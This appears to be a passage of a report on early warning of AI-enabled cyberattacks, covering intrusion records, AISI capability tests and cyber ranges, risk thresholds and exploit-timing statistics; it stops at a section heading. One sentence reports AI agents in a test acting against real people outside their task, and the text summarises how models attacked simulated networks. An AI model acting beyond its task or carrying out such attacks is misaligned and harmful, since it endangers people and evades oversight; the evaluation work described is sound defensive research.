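# Early Warning of Rising Offensive Cyber Capability from AI, and the Shortage of Shared Data on Attackers

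## What early warning means in computer security

In computer security, early warning means detecting a general rise in what attackers can do soon enough for defenders to prepare. It has become more important because AI models can now write software, search it for flaws and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, which helps attackers as well as defenders. An AI-enabled attack is one in which the attacker used an AI model for at least one step, whether or not the victim can tell. Uplift is the extra speed, scale or skill the attacker gains over working without the model. If uplift grew quickly and defenders learned of it only from the damage, they would have missed the chance to repair their systems or change how they monitor them beforehand.

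Any such warning rests in the end on knowledge of individual break-ins, so it helps to begin with one.

### One intrusion, from first scan to theft

In 2017 attackers stole personal data from Equifax, a US company that compiles credit histories. The case predates today's AI models, but *Data Protection*, a public report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the attack from the first scan to the removal of data. The report relies largely on what Equifax officials told GAO.

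In early March a US government team published a notice about a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its owner did not intend. The flaw was in Apache Struts, a common package for building web applications. Two days later, on 10 March, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for it, a stage that security staff call reconnaissance. They found a server still running the flawed version, behind the portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. The intruders then used an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, to enter the portal and confirm that they could run commands there, but they took nothing. Equifax had circulated the government's notice internally, but its mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for that server never received it.

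The flaw would have been a zero-day if attackers had used it before the software's makers knew about it, because the makers would have had zero days to fix it. In this case the warning was public, and attackers and defenders were racing to act on it first.

The theft began on 13 May, in what Equifax described as a separate incident. The attackers sent commands through encrypted connections that the portal already used, so their traffic looked normal. In the databases they could reach, they found personal data along with unencrypted usernames and passwords, which gave them access to 48 databases beyond the three that served the portal. They ran about 9,000 queries and extracted the results in small batches. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but it let the traffic through uninspected because a digital certificate it needed had expired months earlier. On 29 July, after the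 theft had gone on for about 76 days, an administrator replaced the certificate, inspection resumed, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion.

Equifax could reconstruct all this because the attackers had left its logs intact. Such logs are a form of telemetry, the records of activity that a system collects automatically. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists what telemetry typically contains. A firewall log records the time, the source and destination addresses, and whether the connection went through. Logs on a single computer also record details such as running processes and open connections. Nearly all of these records describe legitimate work, so an investigator has to pick out the attacker's steps.

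### What a useful record holds

Investigators can share what they find as indicators of compromise or as techniques. An indicator of compromise is a specific trace of an attack, such as a network address or a file fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents). A technique is a way of carrying out one step of an attack, and defenders usually name it by its entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released on 13 October 2026 has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' ordinary computer networks. The break-in at the Equifax portal would fall under T1190, "Exploit Public-Facing Application".

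An advisory from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives both a list of indicators and a narrative for the same intrusion. In July 2024 attackers entered a US federal agency's network through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing map data. The list has nine entries, of which two are network addresses and seven are file fingerprints. Other organisations can search their own logs for these, and finding a match might help them stop an attack. But CISA cautioned that some of the addresses might also carry legitimate activity, and the list doesn't show how the attackers operated. The narrative describes how they scanned for the flaw with a commercial testing tool, got in 11 days after its disclosure, planted web shells (small programs that let an outsider run commands on a web server), guessed passwords by brute force and reached a database server. CISA gave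 dates for many of these steps and ATT&CK numbers for most of the methods.

Lists of attackers' IP addresses have quickly gone out of date in recent AI-enabled attacks. On 28 November 2025, an intruder broke into an organisation's account on Amazon's cloud service. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, found that the intruder had used a tool to change the source address with every request, so a list of those addresses would have been of almost no use to the next victim.

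A useful record for early warning would include the date, the victim's sector, how the attacker got in, the techniques used in order, the time each step took, the outcome and any evidence that the attacker used AI. The table lists this information for Equifax and the cloud intrusion.

| Field | Equifax, 2017 | Cloud account, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Scan on 10 March; theft from 13 May to late July | 28 November |
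| Sector | Credit reporting | Undisclosed |
| Way in | Known flaw in a public web portal | Valid access keys left in public storage |
| Techniques in order | Scan; exploit; database search; reuse of stored passwords; queries; removal in small encrypted batches | Survey of the account's services; failed tries at administrator roles; replacement of code in an existing function; new keys for an administrator; spread across 19 identities; data collection |
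| Time per step | Disclosure to scan, 2 days; scan to first theft, 64 days; first theft to discovery, about 76 days | Theft of keys to administrator access, 8 minutes; little timing for later steps |
| Outcome | Loss of consumers' personal data | Loss of stored secrets, logs, source code and internal files; use of AI models at the victim's expense |
| Evidence of AI use | None | Circumstantial |

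The two columns do not establish a trend from 64 days to 8 minutes. The intervals measure different things, and the 2025 intruder started with working keys, while the Equifax attackers had to force their way in. A comparison over time requires many records, with the same steps measured in the same way.

The last row is the hardest to fill. Brucato and Clark, who work for the security firm Sysdig, inferred the use of a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from several traces. The intruder's code had thorough error handling and explanatory comments, and appeared very quickly. One script pointed to an online code repository that does not exist. The intruder also tried to enter accounts whose numbers were the digits in ascending or descending order. These numbers look like a model's invention, though a person copying from sample code might leave the same trace. One session was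 named "claude-session". Together the traces are persuasive, but a more careful attacker would have left few of them, and the same attack would have been recorded as an ordinary one.

Amazon's investigators had much firmer evidence in another case. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon found AI-generated attack plans and source code that the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server. Amazon's published indicators for the whole campaign are two network addresses, and the company wrote that detection from such indicators "has limited effectiveness" in this case because the attacker relied on tools that legitimate security testers also use.

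### An alert about one attack, a warning about many

The monitoring software at the federal agency in CISA's advisory flagged one of the attackers' tools on the first server on 15 July 2024, four days after the break-in. Nobody noticed the alert, and the staff responded only to further alerts on 31 July, when the attackers had been inside for three weeks.

An alert of this kind concerns one attack in progress and is useful because somebody can act on it within hours. Prompt action on 15 July would have spared the agency two weeks of intrusion, but it would not have shown whether attackers in general were becoming more capable. These attackers used publicly available tools and an already public flaw, and for one step they tried an exploit for a flaw catalogued in 2016.

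A warning about a trend, unlike an alert, concerns whether attacks of a certain kind are becoming faster, more frequent or easier to mount across all victims. No single organisation's alerts can establish this, so an analyst needs records from many victims over a long period. The analyst also needs a rough estimate of the observation rate, which is the share of all relevant attacks that the records capture. If reports of AI-enabled attacks double in a year, attackers may be using AI twice as often, or investigators may have learned to recognise it. An alert goes to whoever is on duty, while a warning about a trend goes to the people who set budgets, repair deadlines and rules on access to AI models, who need months to act.

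### Capability, use and harm

A warning can also be about capability, use or harm, and confusing these causes a good deal of the disagreement about AI and cyberattacks. Capability is what AI models can do, which developers and outside testers examine in the laboratory. Use is what attackers actually do with the models. Harm means money lost, data stolen or services interrupted. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating all three through capability tests, analysis of the threat landscape and assessment of impact. They found that most of the AI companies that had specified cyber thresholds tied them to capability, such as a model's ability to automate an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. Meta was the exception and based its thresholds on outcomes, such as large-scale fraud.

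Capability, use and harm need not rise together. A model may be able to find zero-days while attackers have no access to it, or don't need it because stolen passwords work well enough. Use can grow with less harm than feared. The attacker in Amazon's case used AI at every stage but, by Amazon's account, largely failed against targets with up-to-date software and moved on to easier ones. Attacks can also do great harm without AI, as at Equifax. And because defenders use AI too, harm might hold steady while capability and use rise.

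In principle, AI models gain a capability before attackers use it, so tests of models give the earliest warning, but they don't show whether anyone will attack that way. Harm is the most certain evidence, but it comes last. Records of attackers using AI fall between the two in timing and certainty, and they are the scarcest of the three.

### What would count as a sudden rise

Attackers have always improved. Here, a rise in their capability is sudden if it clearly exceeds what the earlier trend would predict and arrives faster than defenders can adjust. It can happen along four dimensions.

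Speed here means how long an attacker needs for a step or for a whole attack. A common measure is time to exploit, the interval between the disclosure of a vulnerability (or the release of its patch) and the first known attack that exploits the vulnerability. The interval is negative if the attack came first.

Volume is the number of attacks or victims that one attacker can handle in a given period. The 600 devices in Amazon's case come to about 15 a day, and Amazon judged that this scale would previously have required a significantly larger and more skilled team.

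The skill required is the least expertise someone needs to achieve a given result. Investigators seldom observe it directly. Amazon could rate the own ability of the attacker it investigated as low to medium only because the attacker's notes were publicly accessible. They recorded many failed attempts to adapt when a plan went wrong.

Novelty of method means that attackers are using techniques defenders have not seen before. It is easy to confuse with the use of a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw. An attacker who breaks into a web server through a zero-day has a new exploit but is still using a known technique, listed as T1190 in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and defenders who watch for what intruders do next may still catch the attack. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK added AI-enabled techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. These additions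 are some evidence of novelty, but an entry's date shows when MITRE catalogued a method, and attackers may have used it earlier.

None of the cases above scores high on all four. The cloud intruder was fast, but gained administrator access by a route that defenders had already documented. Amazon's attacker gained in volume and needed little skill, but used well-known techniques throughout. A monitoring system that looked only for new methods would have missed both.

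### Why governments treat the matter as urgent

The most prominent official call to act is *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The heads of six agencies signed it on 22 June 2026. They expect frontier models, the most advanced ones, to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They believe AI already lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between when a vulnerability is discovered and when it is exploited.

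The statement deserves weight as the judgement of people with access to a great deal of intelligence, but it offers little evidence. It contains no figures or cases, and CyberScoop noted that it does not specifically cite secret or classified sources for its conclusion. An outsider therefore cannot check how far the rise has gone, or along which of the four dimensions. Some press reports said the agencies had forecast that the hacking abilities of the leading restricted models would reach the general public within a year, but the published text contains no such forecast.

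Governments are acting on the judgement anyway. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that CISA had cut the time US federal agencies have to fix critical flaws to 72 hours. In the 2024 intrusion, CISA listed the GeoServer flaw as known to be exploited on 15 July, and the attackers used it to enter a second server on 24 July, when the breached agency was still within its deadline. A 72-hour limit counted from the listing would have expired six days earlier. But hurried repairs can break working systems, so officials who impose shorter deadlines would like to know whether attackers really have sped up that much.

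The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts in the United States, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive tasks or for tracking how those abilities change. The experts expect attackers to benefit first, because AI can compress an attacker's work into fewer steps, while repairs and coordination between teams are harder to speed up.

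Better measurement would need many records like the two in the table, available soon after each event, and these mostly do not exist. AI developers, security firms, victims and governments each see part of an attack, but they seldom pool their data. They also often publish late. CISA's advisory on the July 2024 intrusion, for example, appeared in September 2025. The questions are whether a sudden rise in attackers' capability would show up in anyone's data early enough to matter, and what changes in law, incentives or institutions would be needed to combine the scattered data in time.

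## Warnings drawn from tests of AI models

Testing AI models is easier than collecting attack records, because testers need only the model, not cooperation from victims. A test before release can reveal a new ability while only the developer and a few evaluators have access to the model. Tests after release cover models whose developers gave no early access, and they show how quickly an ability spreads from the most advanced models to cheaper ones. Many of the public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' cyberattack abilities since 2023.

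### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A score of 60% on one set of hacking exercises can't be compared with 60% on a harder set. AISI therefore converts scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method.

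AISI uses a suite of self-contained tasks, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. To measure task length, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so AISI can fit the success rate to task length and estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

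If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated *D* at 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. A horizon of 16 minutes would reach 45 minutes after a year at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. People often round the newer figure down. For example, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes an industry adviser who put it at "every four months", which would mean eightfold growth a year, over a third more than AISI's estimate implies.

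The estimate is fairly robust to the choice of models, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Other groups have reached similar figures. AISI calculates that results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. All these estimates use much the same method, so a flaw in the idea of a time horizon would affect them all. One possible flaw is that AI models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

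AISI does not appear to have published a newer doubling time, and its tasks may no longer be long enough to measure one. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Both were far above the earlier trend, but nobody can tell how far, because measuring that requires tasks long enough for the models to start failing. AISI could not say whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

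### Attacks on whole networks

Short tasks test skills one at a time. To see whether a model can use them in sequence, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising an attack. In the range named The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

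AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack on the test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no live defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not tell from the test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

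A newer version of the same model later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that capability can jump without the release of a new model, so an evaluator who tests a model only once, at launch, may miss an increase.

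By December 2026 these ranges were no longer hard enough for the leading models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

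AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public would not get the same results from the released versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network, so the model's times may overstate its ability. These conditions do not easily explain the contrast with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. The contrast also shows a weakness in using Zero Energy for early warning, because results went from no successes to complete success with almost no intermediate results. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

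### From a test result to a threshold

A developer that publishes a risk threshold describes in advance an ability it would consider dangerous. It then chooses tests relevant to that ability, judges from the results whether a model has it, and if so adds safeguards or restricts the model's release.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyberattack capability, High and Critical. According to Jackson and colleagues in January 2026, a model is Critical if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Some other companies define their thresholds by the skill of the attackers a model could help. Amazon's covers people with moderate skill, roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and Microsoft's covers attackers of low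 to medium skill.

Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level. Outside test results fit the definition of that level reasonably well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. AISI judged that its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. The definition is still open to argument because it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI released both models with safeguards, although Critical is its highest rating.

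Jackson and colleagues object that such capability thresholds are rarely based on a specific account of who would attack whom, and how. For example, a model crosses Google's threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how many attackers use the model and what defences they meet, but a capability test measures neither.

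Their remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. In their worked example, on phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages), evidence that a model writes more convincing messages would raise the estimate of harm, but the other variables would limit how much. They also want thresholds to be numerical, so that people can see one approaching. This makes them more useful for early warning than a label such as Critical, which a developer applies once the model already has the ability. However, somebody has to supply the numbers for attackers' behaviour, which can't be obtained from tests.

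### Using real attacks to choose the tests

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had already tried to connect tests with evidence about attackers. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to need rare skill or months of work. They proposed tracking that cost by pricing a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing a basket of typical goods.

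To choose a representative set of attacks, the researchers analysed over 12,000 instances in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, together with data on real break-ins from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and chose seven types, including phishing and malware. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most, using Mandiant's timelines of past attacks and experts' estimates of relative costs. Tests would concentrate on these bottlenecks, measuring for example how long a model takes compared with a person working without AI. The result would be a score for how much the model lowers the cost of each type of attack.

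The experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges and only 1 of the 12 hard ones. That result is now dated, but the study's finding about gaps in existing tests has held up better. It found that those tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping a foothold in a network, where models also showed promise.

Later testing has moved in the direction they recommended. AISI's ranges cover an attack from reconnaissance to takeover, and Irregular, which supplied the 50 challenges under its former name, Pattern Labs, now tests models on real software. The threshold in a later version of Google's safety framework refers to expected harm, so applying it in principle requires the same mix of test results and attack data.

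The selection is also biased, because its misuse cases came from known hacking groups' activity on Google's Gemini. It leaves out attackers who used another company's model or whom Google had failed to recognise.

### How much time a test result gives

A test result helps defenders prepare only if it comes far enough ahead of the attacks. Let *L* be the time from the result until attackers have obtained and adopted the ability, and *R* the time defenders need to respond. The warning time is *W* = *L* − *R*. If *W* is negative, the attacks arrive before defenders are ready, even if defenders start work on the day of the result.

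Developers of closed models can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts. An attacker who cannot get round these controls has to wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with similar abilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the wait at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. It performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on short tasks, and like Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on cyber ranges.

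The newest estimate of the lag is similar, at about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in November matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

Other measurements give longer lags. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed the Chinese model about 8 months behind the frontier, though that figure is an average over five subjects. AISI found the same model 5 months behind on short hacking tasks and more than 7 months behind on The Last Ones, a cyber range. Ranges resemble a real intrusion more closely than the short tasks do, but AISI gives them less weight because it has so few.

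Danger can grow even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind closed ones. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an open-weight model five months behind can handle tasks a little under half as long as the best closed model can, and its own horizon doubles just as fast. I therefore expect the same five-month lag to matter more each year.

Commentators disagree about how valuable the delay is. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute about restricting access to the strongest closed models irrelevant. The dispute still matters if defenders can use the months of delay, as AISI hopes they will. Some attackers, however, face almost no delay. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security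 Centre (NCSC) had found attackers using illegal resellers of model access as well as cheap open models.

Attackers also need time to adopt the models they can obtain, and there is little evidence on how long this takes. The NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026. If GLM-5.2, released in June, is typical of the open models used in those attacks, adoption took about three months, and the whole lag since Opus 4.6 in February was about seven months. The link between GLM-5.2 and the attacks is an assumption.

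The table compares lags of 4 and 10 months. The 4-month lag is the shortest in AISI's July estimate and assumes immediate adoption. The 10-month lag is the longest in that estimate plus three months for adoption. The 3-day response time is the new US federal deadline for critical flaws, and the other two response times are illustrative.

| Defenders' task | Response time | Warning time, 4-month lag | Warning time, 10-month lag |
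|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a known critical flaw | 3 days | Almost 4 months | Almost 10 months |
| Change how a network is monitored | 6 months | −2 months | 4 months |
| Replace an outdated system | 18 months | −14 months | −8 months |

Delays in testing shorten the warning further. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the result on 1 December, after OpenAI had released the model. Testing can also stop altogether. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people outside their task. AISI reported the incident in August and could not resume most testing until around the start of October.

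### Could tests make attack data unnecessary?

Someone who had to choose between tests and attack records might reasonably choose tests. An evaluator knows which model acted and can give every new model the same tasks, while an investigator often has to guess whether an attacker used AI. Test results also come earlier than attack records. Open-weight models have trailed the most advanced models by a fairly regular interval, so officials can estimate when an ability will become generally available and prepare for that date without knowing how many attackers have begun to use it.

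The NCSC has already acted on a test, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency urged organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. If it had waited for victims to confirm the danger, organisations would have had less time to prepare.

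This is a good case for acting on tests, but attack data is still necessary. The ranges leave out people who notice an intruder and respond. This omission matters more for some victims than for others. At the US agency breached in 2024, staff overlooked an alert for about two weeks, whereas a bank with a round-the-clock security team might react in minutes. Only records of real attacks, including failed ones, can show how often defenders stop an attacker who uses AI.

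Tests can also understate a model's ability when the set-up fails to bring out everything the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. AISI accepts some of this on purpose, because its token limit and simple supporting software keep results comparable over time. Even on the ranges, where AISI allowed 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A patient attacker with a larger budget might get further than AISI did. Nobody knows whether under-elicitation cancels out the error from testing without defenders, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

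Tests of AI models help least in predicting how attackers will adopt them. Mythos Preview's results appeared in April 2026, yet in late September Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that observers had seen no rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software patches. In November the NCSC did describe a rise, but it said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker would lack. They had gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. Success rates on increasingly difficult cyber ranges would not have predicted that pattern.

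AISI's cost figures came closer. In July it estimated that a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheapest model got less far. Evaluators might have anticipated some of the rise by tracking the price of ordinary attacks, as DeepMind proposed. They would still need dated records of real attacks to learn how far prices must fall before attackers change their habits, and how many months that takes.

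## Warnings drawn from records of real attacks

Tests of AI models can't show when attackers adopt a new ability or how often it works against defended targets, so an early-warning system also needs measurements of real attacks. The main candidates are time to exploit, the time from entry to data theft, the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit, the volume of AI-enabled activity, and the prices of attack tools on criminal markets. Security firms publish most of these figures, usually once a year and from their own customers' cases. A change in any of these measurements might come from AI, from other changes in what attackers do, or from a change in which cases reach the firm.

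### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the gap between a flaw's disclosure or patch and the first known attack, and analysts usually average it over many vulnerabilities. The average leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited. It also makes the exploitation of recent flaws look faster than it is. If attackers have already exploited a flaw disclosed a month ago, the gap is at most a month, and flaws that take longer to exploit will enter the average only later.

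Google's Mandiant put the average time to exploitation at 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and at five days for vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023. AI can hardly explain that fall. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that little concrete evidence of generative AI in cyberattacks had appeared before early 2024. Automated scanning and the quick publication of sample exploits are more likely causes.

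The *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) from the security firm CrowdStrike records 42% more zero-days exploited before public disclosure in 2025 than in 2024, though the total was only in the dozens. Each of these has a negative interval between disclosure and exploitation, so a larger number of them lowers the average even if attackers take just as long as before to exploit flaws that are already public. Anyone looking for the effect of AI should therefore measure the two groups separately. A shorter delay for public flaws would be stronger evidence of that effect, because a model can compare the software before and after a patch, locate the flaw and draft an exploit.

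Unit 42, the incident-response and research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers start scanning for a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its announcement. But scanning is easy to automate without AI, and it isn't an attack. At Equifax, the theft began 64 days after the scan. The measured time from announcement to first attack can also shrink because investigators look harder and find earlier attacks.

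### Time from entry to data theft

In the fastest quarter of cases with confirmed data theft, attackers went from the initial break-in to the theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. The 72-minute figure, the most quoted of 2026, comes from Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, which draws on more than 750 cases from October 2024 to September 2025.

So 72 minutes is the 25th percentile of the time to theft, and the median of all cases was two days. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper for governments, is also wrong to describe 72 minutes as the median of the fastest intrusions. The figure is the slowest time in the fastest quarter of cases. The median of that quarter must be under an hour, because 22% of all cases reached theft in less than an hour.

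The fourfold drop looks less dramatic beside the report's other percentages. In 2024, 19% of cases reached theft within an hour, so at least 19% did so within 72 minutes. In 2025, 25% did so within 72 minutes, an increase of at most six percentage points. The share within an hour rose by only three points. If Unit 42 had measurable times for a few hundred cases in each year, chance alone could account for a change of two or three points.

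The drop is still larger than the earlier trend would predict. According to Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (2025), the fastest quarter of attacks in 2024 were three times as fast as in 2021, or about 44% faster each year. At that pace, the 2025 figure would have been close to 200 minutes. But the samples differ. Palo Alto Networks responded to over 500 attacks in 2024 and over 750 in the following period, and Unit 42 notes a shift towards larger clients with more mature security. Unit 42 also emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends, sometimes using only a small part of the data.

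Unit 42's evidence does not show that AI caused the acceleration, although Palo Alto Networks' announcement of the findings, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), presents the 72 minutes under the heading "AI Is Compressing the Attack Timeline". The full report describes a simulation in which an AI-assisted attack reached data theft in 25 minutes. This shows that AI can make theft fast, but not that it did so in these cases. Unit 42 does not compare the times of attackers who used AI with the times of those who did not.

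The same report contains several other possible explanations. Weaknesses in how organisations manage accounts and passwords played a material role in nearly 90% of investigations, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password can skip the slow work of breaking in. Attackers encrypted files in 78% of extortion cases, down from 92% a year earlier, so more of them may be going straight to stealing data. Better defence could also make attacks look faster, because if security teams stop more of the slow intrusions before any theft, those cases drop out of the calculation.

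CrowdStrike measures an earlier stage with breakout time, the average time between an attacker's first access and their move onto another system in criminal intrusions. It has published this average for five years, which makes it easier to tell a jump from a steady improvement.

| Year | Average breakout time | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
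| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

CrowdStrike calls the latest change a 65% increase in speed, which is equivalent to a 40% reduction in time. The average fell by about 21% a year from 2021 to 2024. Another fall of that size would have brought it to 38 minutes, but the actual figure was about nine minutes lower. This is some of the better public evidence of a sudden rise in speed, though a few more or fewer slow intrusions could move the average by several minutes.

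Attackers can be very fast without AI. In one case, which CrowdStrike describes without mentioning AI, a criminal group phoned an employee of a US law firm and persuaded them to grant remote access to a workstation. Within three minutes the group had downloaded an ordinary file-transfer program and tried to send data out. A firewall blocked the attempt, so the group switched to Google Drive and began copying files there about a minute later.

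### The number of vulnerabilities exploited

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports, using figures from the security firm VulnCheck, that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

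A steady share sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities is the share multiplied by the total:

- 2025: 1.4% of just under 50,000 is just under 700.
- 2026, to mid-November: 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400.

At the same pace, the full-year totals for 2026 would be about 114,000 recorded vulnerabilities and 1,600 exploited ones. These figures are calculated from rounded numbers, so VulnCheck's own tallies could differ. If the true share for 2026 were 1.3% or 1.5%, the count to mid-November would be 1,300 or 1,500, still roughly double. The count matters more to defenders than the share, because they have to fix every exploited flaw regardless of how many others go unexploited.

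The steady share is also a little surprising. If researchers were using AI to find large numbers of obscure flaws that attackers would ignore, the share should have fallen. Perhaps the new flaws are as useful to attackers as the old ones, or perhaps attackers are also using AI to exploit more of them and the two effects cancel out. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

The comparison is also incomplete. Attackers have had little time to exploit vulnerabilities disclosed in October or November, so the count for 2026 will probably grow. The count includes only exploitation that somebody notices and reports to a public catalogue, so more monitoring raises it even if attackers do nothing new. It also doesn't measure harm, because each exploited vulnerability counts once, however many victims it has.

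### Counting AI-enabled attacks

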